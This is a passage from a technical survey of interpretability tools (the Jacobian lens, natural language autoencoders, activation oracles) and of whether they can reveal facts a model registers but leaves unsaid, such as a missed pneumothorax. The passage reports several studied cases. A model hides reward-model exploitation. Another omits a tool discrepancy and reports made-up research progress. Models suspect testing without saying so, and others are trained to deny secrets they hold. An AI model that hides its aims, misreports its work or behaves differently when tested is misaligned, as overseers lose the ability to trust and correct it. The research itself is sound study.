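Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens (July 2026), measures the effect that a small change in a hidden state would have on the final-layer states at the same position and at every later one. It represents these effects with a grid of numbers called the *Jacobian matrix*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in the *i*th number of the final state per unit of change in the *j*th number of the earlier state.

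The researchers computed these matrices on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged them:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over the position *t* of the changed state, the position *t′* of the affected state, and the texts. Each layer gets a single matrix. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by that matrix and then apply the unembedding:

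$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Sorting the tokens by their scores gives a ranked list of words.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context. Suppose a direction in the hidden state encodes a collapsed lung, and that strengthening it slightly changes two logits as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Context | Change in "yes" | Change in "collapse" |
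|---|---|---|
| "Is the lung collapsed?" | +3 | +1 |
| "Is the lung normal?" | −3 | +1 |
| A story about the patient | 0 | +4 |
| **Average** | **0** | **+2** |

The direction strongly affects "yes" in two contexts, but the effects cancel. "Collapse" remains because the direction makes it more likely in all three contexts.

On the Mars question, the J-lens lists "color", then "Mars", then "red" from earlier to later layers. Across six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, it recovered that step more reliably than the other two lenses.

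### The J-space

The J-lens gives every token its own direction. The vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so some mixture of these directions can reproduce almost any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time. Their *J-space* contains the states that a short sum can produce:

$$h=\sum_{i\in S}a_i v_i,\qquad a_i\ge 0,\qquad |S|\le k$$

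Here *v* is the direction for token *i*, and *S* is a set of at most *k* tokens, with *k* usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an ordinary hidden state is the short sum closest to that state. This part accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in hidden states. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study's main model, it holds meaningful words from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly give the next token.

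### Soccer becomes rugby

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" appeared prominently in the J-lens list. The researchers measured how much of the hidden state lay along the "Soccer" direction and how much along the "Rugby" direction, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "Rugby".

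It isn't surprising that J-lens directions influence what the model says, since the method finds them by their effect on words. The comparison with the rest of a concept's representation is more informative. To get that representation, the researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it had a much larger effect:

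| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

However, the researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size. Variance grows with the square of length, so a part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole. Equal scaling enlarged the J-space part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that a J-space swap affects reports far more than an equally large swap of the remainder, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size.

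The remainder's small effect could have passed through the J-space if later layers recomputed the concept from the remainder. To check, the researchers repeated the swap while *clamping* the concept's J-lens directions, holding the amounts along them at their values from the unaltered run. The effect fell to zero. However, they clamped every position and layer, and if that included the last layers, the result was almost guaranteed, because a token's J-lens direction there nearly matches the row of the unembedding matrix that determines its logit. Clamping that direction therefore fixes the logit too.

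A second clamping test largely avoids this problem. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to represent "spider" internally without outputting the word. Swapping that internal concept for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken concept produced the matching new answer 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. Clamping the unspoken concept while swapping the remainder reduced the 28% to 6%. Because clamping "spider" does not also fix the model's score for "6", this is better evidence that the remainder works mostly through the J-space.

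### Injected thoughts

The researchers also told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. While the model read the question, they added the J-lens direction for "lightning" to its hidden states. The model reported a thought about lightning, but did not mention lightning until it had to name the thought. In tests with 100 concepts, it named the injected one in most trials. Injecting the remainder of a concept's representation rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength.

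These reports depended on a small number of attention heads. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads in the J-space's layers that best copied J-lens directions from one position to another, the reporting rate fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads didn't lower it. A model might therefore represent a pneumothorax at the description's tokens, in a form it could put into words, and still omit it because these heads don't copy it to the answer.

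Viswanath reports a similar split in a forum comment. The model never named concepts injected outside the J-space, but a tool that describes hidden states in free text identified nearly all of them. The injected-thought test may not work on every model. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that an earlier version of the test, which did not use J-lens directions, failed on that model.

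### The same passage under two questions

In the experiment most relevant to omissions, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a short passage preceded by one of two questions, and changed only the question. One question asked for the next word, which requires the model to use some property of the passage, such as its tense, without naming it. The other asked the model to name that property. The researchers then counted the positions in the passage where the property's name was among the top ten words in the J-lens.

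One passage led up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", which is an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens at any position. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared at three positions. The paper describes six such pairs:

| Property of the passage | Property's name in the lens when predicting the next word | Property's name in the lens when naming the property |
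|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of the next word | Never | At 3 positions |
| Tense | Never | At some positions |
| British or American spelling | At few or no positions | At several positions |
| Formal or informal register | At few or no positions | At several positions |
| Singular or plural | At few or no positions | At several positions |
| Tone | At few or no positions | At several positions |

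The predicted words fitted the property every time. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour". So it registered and used the property under both questions, and the question determined whether it was ready to name the property.

Six examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the paper gives no overall rate. The count also includes only the correct name, but a question about parts of speech might make "noun" and "verb" appear in the lens output along with "adjective". If so, part of the effect would come from the topic of the question rather than from anything the model had computed about the passage.

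The line-length task provides firmer evidence, because the researchers ran it on eleven passages and also intervened. They changed every number in the forties in the lens to the matching number in the sixties. These are the results for one passage:

| Task | Positions with a number in the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | Lines break at about the right width | No change |
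| Give the line length | 20 | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | More than 20 | "F" | "S" |

The model needs the length for all three tasks, but the number enters the J-space only when the model has to state it or reason with it. Numbers appeared at the most positions in the last task, even though the model never wrote one. So whether a word enters the J-space depends on more than whether the answer will contain it.

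### From grammar to the pneumothorax

Gurnee and colleagues did not test narrow and open instructions about medical findings, so applying their result to the nodule report is an inference. A request for a nodule work-up, placed before the scan description, might act like the request for the next word. The model could encode the pneumothorax and even let it affect the advice, as in the example of the unexplained same-day referral, without any word for the emergency entering the J-space. The model would then have no ready statement about the emergency to withhold. An open instruction would change how the model encodes the finding, as well as permitting the model to mention it.

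Other results from the same paper are evidence against this. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks the researchers tried, including those that weren't about the language. Some properties evidently enter the J-space even when the model isn't asked about them.

The same may be true of dangers. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. Before the model had read what the user wanted, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe" and "safely". The pretrained version of the model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, showed only words such as "pain" and "feels" at that point.

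A tension pneumothorax is more like an overdose than a part of speech. If the description names it, the finding probably enters the J-space as the model reads and is lost later. The pattern from the paired questions seems more likely when the description gives only the signs, such as a thin pleural line, and an earlier instruction has directed the model to the nodule.

A researcher could test this on an open model with the urgent and calm texts from the probe design. They would put the instruction before the text and count how often words such as "urgent" and "emergency" appear in the lens. If the words appear for urgent texts under both instructions, the model has the judgement in a form it can put into words and drops it afterwards. If they appear only under the open instruction, the result matches the result from the paired questions. The researcher should then swap "urgent" for "routine"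 to check whether the word affects the report.

### Could the nodule crowd out the pneumothorax?

The paper's title refers to *global workspace theory*, the theory that people become conscious of information when it enters a small shared store that many parts of the brain can access. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discuss the results in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In their account, inattentional blindness happens because the store's capacity is limited, and people miss the gorilla when counting passes fills it.

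They call the J-space a landmark finding but point out differences from the brain, including its capacity. The J-space holds about 25 active words, while estimates of human working memory are typically three or four items. If the J-space has that much room, a nodule should not displace a pneumothorax. But many of the 25 words are facets of one idea, and later analyses found only about six separate ideas across all layers, with one or two in any one layer.

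In those analyses, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were in the lens at a time. When the words shared a category, nearly all 80 were there, including some the model had not reached yet. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals mostly disappeared after a single colour. A long passage about the nodule might clear the pneumothorax from the J-space in the same way, but that too is an inference, and a nodule and a collapsed lung are more closely related than animals and colours.

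Dehaene and Naccache also note that the brain keeps information active through feedback loops. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. This matters less for omissions than it may seem, because a later token can still attend to the description and bring the pneumothorax back after it has left the J-space.

Their other reservation concerns *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. They suggest showing a model an image at varying contrast and checking whether the matching word switches on abruptly. A chest X-ray with a gradually fainter pleural line would suit that test well. Gurnee and colleagues ran a related experiment with text, blending the input vectors of two country names. The hidden state followed the proportions of the blend in early layers, but from about 38% of the way through the model, it settled near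 one country or the other. A borderline X-ray finding might likewise disappear from the later layers instead of remaining as a faint possibility.

### Telling a model to ignore something

Models have some control over what enters the J-space. The researchers asked Claude models to copy an unrelated sentence and varied what the prompt said about a concept, such as citrus fruits. They then checked whether the concept, or an example of it such as "orange", reached the top of the lens during the copying:

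| What the prompt says about the concept | Presence in the lens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About zero |
| It is irrelevant to the task | Low, but above zero |
| "Do not think about" it | About the same as a bare mention |
| A bare mention, with no instruction | High |
| Concentrate on it | Slightly higher than a bare mention |

Telling a model that something is irrelevant reduces its presence without removing it, while telling the model not to think about it has little effect. People have a similar problem when they try not to think of a white bear. The wording of the instruction also matters a great deal. When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to count characters silently, between 14% and 56% of the numbers in the lens were correct, depending on the phrasing.

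If this carries over to scans, a pneumothorax gains an advantage just from being named in the description. Telling the model that other findings are irrelevant might weaken that advantage more than Shin's instruction to mention nothing else. A hospital that wants a short report could then make a dangerous omission more likely by telling the model that the rest of the scan doesn't matter.

A model seems to need the J-space to deliberately avoid naming something. Dehaene and Naccache describe a test in which a passage implied France without naming it, and the prompt asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. A model that deliberately conceals a pneumothorax may therefore have to keep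 it in the J-space, while one that simply writes about the nodule may not. If further tests confirm this difference, it could help distinguish deliberate concealment from omission.

### Noticed but not mentioned

The lens often shows assessments that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a case in which the lens showed "ERROR" as a model read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out.

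An audit of Claude Opus 4.5 found something closer to a real omission. When the model searched for recent interpretability research, the auditor returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these results out of its answer and reported made-up research progress instead. While it was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model had apparently taken the results for a *prompt injection*, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. The results were in fact fake, but the lens output doesn't prove that the model left them out because it suspected this.

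In another test, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 questions with no accepted right answer and made it begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option anyway.

In the most controlled example, researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in the *reward models* that score answers during training, and to hide this aim from users. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the lens, even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list of words mostly about AI and chat assistants.

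### How far to trust the list of words

The J-lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and "pneumothorax" usually takes several. In the paper's examples, "blackmail" appeared only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a *template lens* for longer words by averaging the hidden states just before each word in specially written passages. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. However, someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

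The list also doesn't show how its words relate to one another. "Lung" and "collapse" could come from a sentence describing a collapsed lung or from one ruling it out. Radiologists rule out many findings in their reports, so comparison with a matching text is as necessary here as it is for probes.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain why the readings are poor in early layers. Let *f* be the computation that turns a hidden state into the average of the final states at its own and later positions. If hidden states followed a normal distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of *f*:

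$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_f(h)\right]=\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Real hidden states don't follow that distribution, and *f* isn't linear. Both errors grow with the number of layers remaining, so the lens could miss a finding in the early layers that the model can put into words.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. When they rebuilt the lens on Qwen3-8B from the strongest 20% of pairs, it showed a known unspoken concept in an average of 22.1 places per prompt, up from 18.7, so the original method misses some concepts that a better one can find.

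Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. He reproduced the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He finds the evidence for a shared working memory convincing, especially the experiments that swapped unspoken steps. But he expects the lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, so he recommends using it mainly to generate hypotheses that other methods can test.

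*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two versions of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. The main measure was how well each lens predicted the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at this. In the GPT-2 test, the J-lens was also worse at predicting the following few tokens, which is more concerning, but the test did not look for unspoken concepts.

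If the lens shows "fake", researchers usually have no independent way to verify that the model had made that judgement. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) avoids this problem by using a specially built model that sometimes outputs a marker, so researchers can test whether the lens readings predict it. In readings taken just before the reply, the words from Anthropic's paper predicted the marker with a median AUC of only 0.53 across four sets of prompts. A longer word list raised the median to 0.72, with results ranging from 0.52 to 0.82. A search for the pneumothorax could fail in the same way if the researcher looks for "urgent" and the model's nearest word is "danger".

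## Can another model translate hidden states into words?

A probe detects only the property a researcher chose in advance, so a probe for urgency would miss a drug interaction in the same patient record. An omitted fact is often one that nobody thought to look for. The Jacobian lens does not require researchers to choose a property first, but it gives a list of single tokens without showing how they relate. A sentence such as "the left lung has collapsed, which is an emergency, but the user asked about the nodule" would be more useful. An *activation verbaliser* is a language model trained to write such sentences from another model's hidden states.

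### From hidden state to text and back

The obvious way to train a verbaliser would be to show it hidden states with correct descriptions, but nobody knows what the correct descriptions are. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by scoring a description on whether a second model can rebuild the hidden state from it. Anthropic published their method, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, which they call the target:

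1. The target processes some text, and the researchers save the hidden state *h* at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. They rescale it to length 1.
2. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with *h* inserted where one token's embedding would normally go. It writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. It never receives the original text.
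3. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target that ends at the layer *h* came from, reads only *z* and produces an estimate of *h*.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the hidden state and the estimate:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h,z}\left[\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning because its output is a series of sampled words. In the open versions, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

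This loss does not require readable English, and in some early experiments the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*, in which both copies train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus reads texts cut off at random points and writes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. A penalty later keeps the verbaliser close to what it learned from these summaries. The warm start makes the descriptions readable, but it also trains the verbaliser to imitate guesses from a model that had only the text.

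The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The score is one minus the ratio of the NLA's error to the error from always guessing the average hidden state. If those errors are 0.15 and 0.50, the score is 0.70. The warm start alone typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

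At a score of 0.7, the translation loses nearly a third of the variation in the hidden states. If a pneumothorax accounted for 1% of that variation, a description that left it out would still score about 0.69. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation, so a description could in principle miss every word the model is ready to produce and still score well. A finding's absence from the description is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state doesn't contain it.

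### What nobody thought to ask

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A probe for this would have been hard to think of in advance.

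Another of their cases is close to an omission. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code execution tool rigged to return 492. The model was told to report results accurately, but it answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

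A separate method that traces influences through the network confirmed that the model had computed its own answer early and that this answer outweighed the tool's result. This supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but it does not confirm that the model registered the discrepancy. The descriptions are the main evidence for that.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed a hidden state from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's own hidden state. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house". So the description contained information about something that influences the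 rhyme, although using the word "mouse" in the edit might also directly make the model more likely to write it.

### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

The main application so far is detecting *unverbalised evaluation awareness*, in which a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

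Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had another model check the NLA description at each one for signs of this suspicion. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions showed it. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the descriptions indicated awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. They also did so 16% of the time in a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned any suspicion in that test. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%.

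The 26% rate depends on counting a response as positive if any one of 50 tokens has a positive description. If each token independently had a 0.6% chance of a positive description, 26% of responses would contain at least one. The researchers therefore recommend using these rates to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

Nobody can observe that belief directly, so there is no ground truth to check the descriptions against. The researchers tried three indirect checks:

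- They compared tests with real use. The measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In a sample of 50 internal coding sessions, only two were positive, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They computed a direction from prompts that told the model it was being tested. Adding this direction to the hidden states raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
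- They rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that these checks show some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they object that this state need not be a belief about being tested, because a representation of benchmark formatting would respond the same way. One of the descriptions counted as awareness supports their point, since it only called the text "consistent with swebench task format".

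Formatting explains the second check less convincingly, because the direction came from explicit statements about testing. But that check mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect an idea the researchers added. There is good evidence that Opus 4.6 often represents something about tests that it doesn't mention, but weaker evidence that it believes it is being tested.

The method also misses cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 tokens covered only a small part of each long response, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion showed no sign of it.

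Researchers could instead ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model reread the conversation and reach a conclusion it hadn't reached before. The verbaliser sees only one hidden state, which limits how much it can infer, but it can still guess.

### Invented details

For the rabbit couplet, the description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA named a historical source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common in tests on ordinary text and that further training didn't reduce them. The invented details usually fitted the topic, which makes them harder to notice.

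Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important findings by another method. For example, an urgent chest problem mentioned in descriptions throughout a nodule report is worth investigating, but a single mention of a large collapse on the right side is not good evidence of its size or side.

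They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Removing true claims worsened it more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify any single claim.

All these tests used claims about the input text, which anyone can check. The same rules may not work for claims about what the model was thinking. A verbaliser that misreads a state as suspicion might misread the neighbouring states in the same way, which would make the mistake look reliable.

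### Asking questions about a hidden state

An *activation oracle* is a verbaliser that answers questions. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle was a fine-tuned copy of the target. The researchers gave it a question, such as "Is this statement true?", alongside placeholder tokens, and added the target's hidden states to the oracle's own states at those tokens. They trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words just before or after those the hidden states came from.

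Oracles take less compute to train than NLAs, and a researcher could ask them directly whether the patient has a second urgent problem. But the question also reveals what a plausible answer would look like. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed when they should have expressed uncertainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question raised or lowered scores by up to 10 points.

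*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes oracles giving answers too vague to refute, and confidently inventing details when the researchers pressed for them. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways, which made the oracles easier to use but only slightly more capable.

Researchers can get better confidence estimates if they know the possible answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, 2026) tested four oracles on recovering secret words and found that scoring each candidate word worked better than letting the oracle write freely. When listing candidates wasn't possible, agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence. However, a candidate list has the same limitation as a probe, because someone must think of the right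 answer, such as a pneumothorax, before testing for it.

A negative answer from an oracle can also reflect a weakness in the oracle. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to put particular concepts into words even when the hidden states contain them.

### Does the description come from the hidden state?

A verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might recover the input text from the hidden state and describe that, or fill in the rest from its own knowledge. The description could then be accurate without revealing anything about the target model beyond its input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues first raised this objection in September 2025, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They call information *privileged* if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs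 and outputs.

They tested two methods. *Patchscopes* inserts a hidden state into an untrained copy of the model. *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions about hidden states, and activation oracles extend this approach. Earlier studies had tested both on facts such as the currency of a country named in the input. Li and colleagues added a control that received the input text and the question but no hidden states. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

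| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

So a high score on this test doesn't show that a verbaliser reads anything beyond the input.

The next experiment tested whether the hidden states contain enough of the input text for a verbaliser to answer questions from that text alone. The researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's hidden states at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which averaged 64% on the same questions, compared with 61% for LIT using the same layer. LIT could therefore have reached its score by reconstructing the text, though this doesn't prove that it did.

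To separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people. The prompt gave a person's name, and the verbaliser had to state facts such as the person's country or favourite food. In one version, the facts matched what the name would suggest. A second version shuffled the facts among the people, and a third used made-up names and made-up facts. The average accuracies for Llama were:

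| Facts in the target's training | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the person's name | 15.2% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Shuffled | 1.2% | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| Entirely made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the name was a clue to it, and 3% after the facts were shuffled. Even when it read hidden states from a target model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes did better on the shuffled facts, partly because it had one attempt per layer, which makes a correct guess more likely when there are few possible sports or games.

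The researchers also reversed the roles, teaching the made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser would have found nothing, but LIT averaged 27% accuracy and Patchscopes 37%. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible values. But only the verbaliser had learned those values, so even the lucky guesses came from its own knowledge.

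Another possible explanation for the low scores on shuffled and made-up facts is that the hidden states barely contained them, so the verbaliser had little to report. A target model can learn that someone likes a certain food without retrieving that fact whenever it processes the person's name. In an easier version of the made-up test, a linear probe averaged only 25%, about the same as LIT.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own version of the data. Training raised the accuracy of the oracles for open models from about 5% to about 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had been trained to read only the original models, not the versions with the new facts, so at least some of the information came from the targets' hidden states, though not much for the open models.

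Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. An NLA receives no question that could hint at an answer, and its training texts are too long to copy in full into its 500 tokens. But the objection still applies, because its descriptions sometimes quote the input and its warm start trains it to describe text.

### What a fair test requires

These results suggest several conditions for a fair test of a verbaliser. The tested fact must not be stated in the input, inferable from it, or something the verbaliser learned in training. Independent evidence, such as a probe or the target's behaviour, must show that the hidden state contains the fact. A control model should receive the input and the same question without the hidden state. Li and colleagues also suggest using cases where the target and the verbaliser give different answers to the same text, and checking whether the verbaliser's answer changes when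 it receives the target's hidden states.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description on whether it is true of the hidden state and whether it is grounded in it. A verbaliser that guesses correctly makes a true claim that is not grounded. The study uses stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the researchers know exactly what each hidden state should contain.

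The pneumothorax fails the first condition because it is in the input. If a description contains the word "pneumothorax", the verbaliser may only have recovered part of the text, and a mention of "emergency" may be the verbaliser's own medical judgement. Cases that the target misjudges would be more informative. Suppose the target, under an open instruction, mistakes a harmless skin fold for a collapsed lung and reports an emergency, but the verbaliser doesn't make this mistake when given the text. If the description of the target's hidden state during the nodule report also mentions an emergency, the judgement probably came from the target.

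### Models trained to keep a secret

Another way to get ground truth is to train a model to hold a fact and not reveal it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of these models. One gives hints about a secret word, as in the game Taboo, but never states it. Another follows an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it. The third learned the user's gender during training and gives advice suited to it, but denies knowing it.

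The researchers tried to uncover the secrets with *black-box* methods, which use only the model's input and output text, and *white-box* methods, which use its internals. In the best black-box methods, the researchers wrote part of the conversation for the model, for example by starting its reply with "My secret is:" and letting it continue. The white-box methods included the logit lens and *sparse autoencoders*, which break a hidden state into a small number of learned features. The researchers then had a smaller language model guess the secret from the results.

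The table compares the methods on prompts that directly asked for the secret. The white-box percentages and the oracle results come from Karvonen and colleagues, who later tried activation oracles on these models:

| Secret | Best black-box method | Best earlier white-box method | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | Mostly failed | 4% | 21% |
| Encoded instruction | Over 90% | 52% | 59% |
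| User's gender | Over 90% | Below the black-box methods | At least equal to black-box |

Guessing the gender would be right half the time, so high scores there are less impressive than the same scores on the other tasks.

The white-box methods did worse partly because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it. Cywiński and colleagues found the secret in the hidden states for only some of the responses to direct questions. With ordinary prompts, where the model had to use the secret to answer well, white-box methods improved the guesses in most settings. They generally did not help when applied to the original model, which had no secret.

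White-box methods looked much better on Taboo in an earlier draft of the study. The models in that draft had trained almost entirely on data about their secret, which biased their hidden states towards it. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations, and the advantage disappeared. Tests on narrowly trained models can therefore exaggerate how easily a tool would find a secret in other models.

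NLAs can also recover some of these secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes subtracting the original model's hidden states from the Taboo model's and giving the difference to a verbaliser, which recovered the secret word for most of the models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses Taboo models to address the objection that a verbaliser may only be recovering the input. Models with different secret words receive the same user message, so a verbaliser can't identify a model's word by copying that message. However, once the model starts giving hints, a verbaliser could work out the word from them.

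For the nodule report, a researcher could similarly subtract the hidden states for the calm text from those for the urgent text. Whatever the two runs share, including the nodule and the instruction, would mostly cancel out.

### Is a trained secret like an ordinary omission?

Like the model with the nodule report, the secret-keeping models can all produce information that they leave out. The encoded instruction is the closest match because the omitted fact is in the prompt, while the Taboo word and the user's gender are stored in the model's weights.

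The models in the two studies were silent for different reasons. Cywiński and colleagues trained theirs to resist direct questions, whereas most of the models in Shin's radiology study reported the pneumothorax once the instruction was open-ended. A black-box method with a 90% success rate adds little when asking works almost every time. The method also shows only what a model can produce after the researcher changes the conversation, not what its hidden states contained while it was silent.

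A secret-keeping model has to use the word "gold" in some form to give hints about it, but a model can write a report on a nodule without using the information that there is also a pneumothorax. An ordinary omission may therefore leave less for a verbaliser to find. The direct questions are a better comparison than the hints, because a model can refuse to answer without using the hidden fact. If a verbaliser finds no pneumothorax in the hidden states behind the report, the verbaliser may have missed it, or the model may not have been representing it at that point.

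### When one detail matters

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether NLA descriptions can support distinctions as fine as whether a pneumothorax is growing or shrinking, a single detail that may determine whether it is an emergency. Denamganaï gave a released reconstructor two descriptions and checked which one produced a vector closer to the true hidden state.

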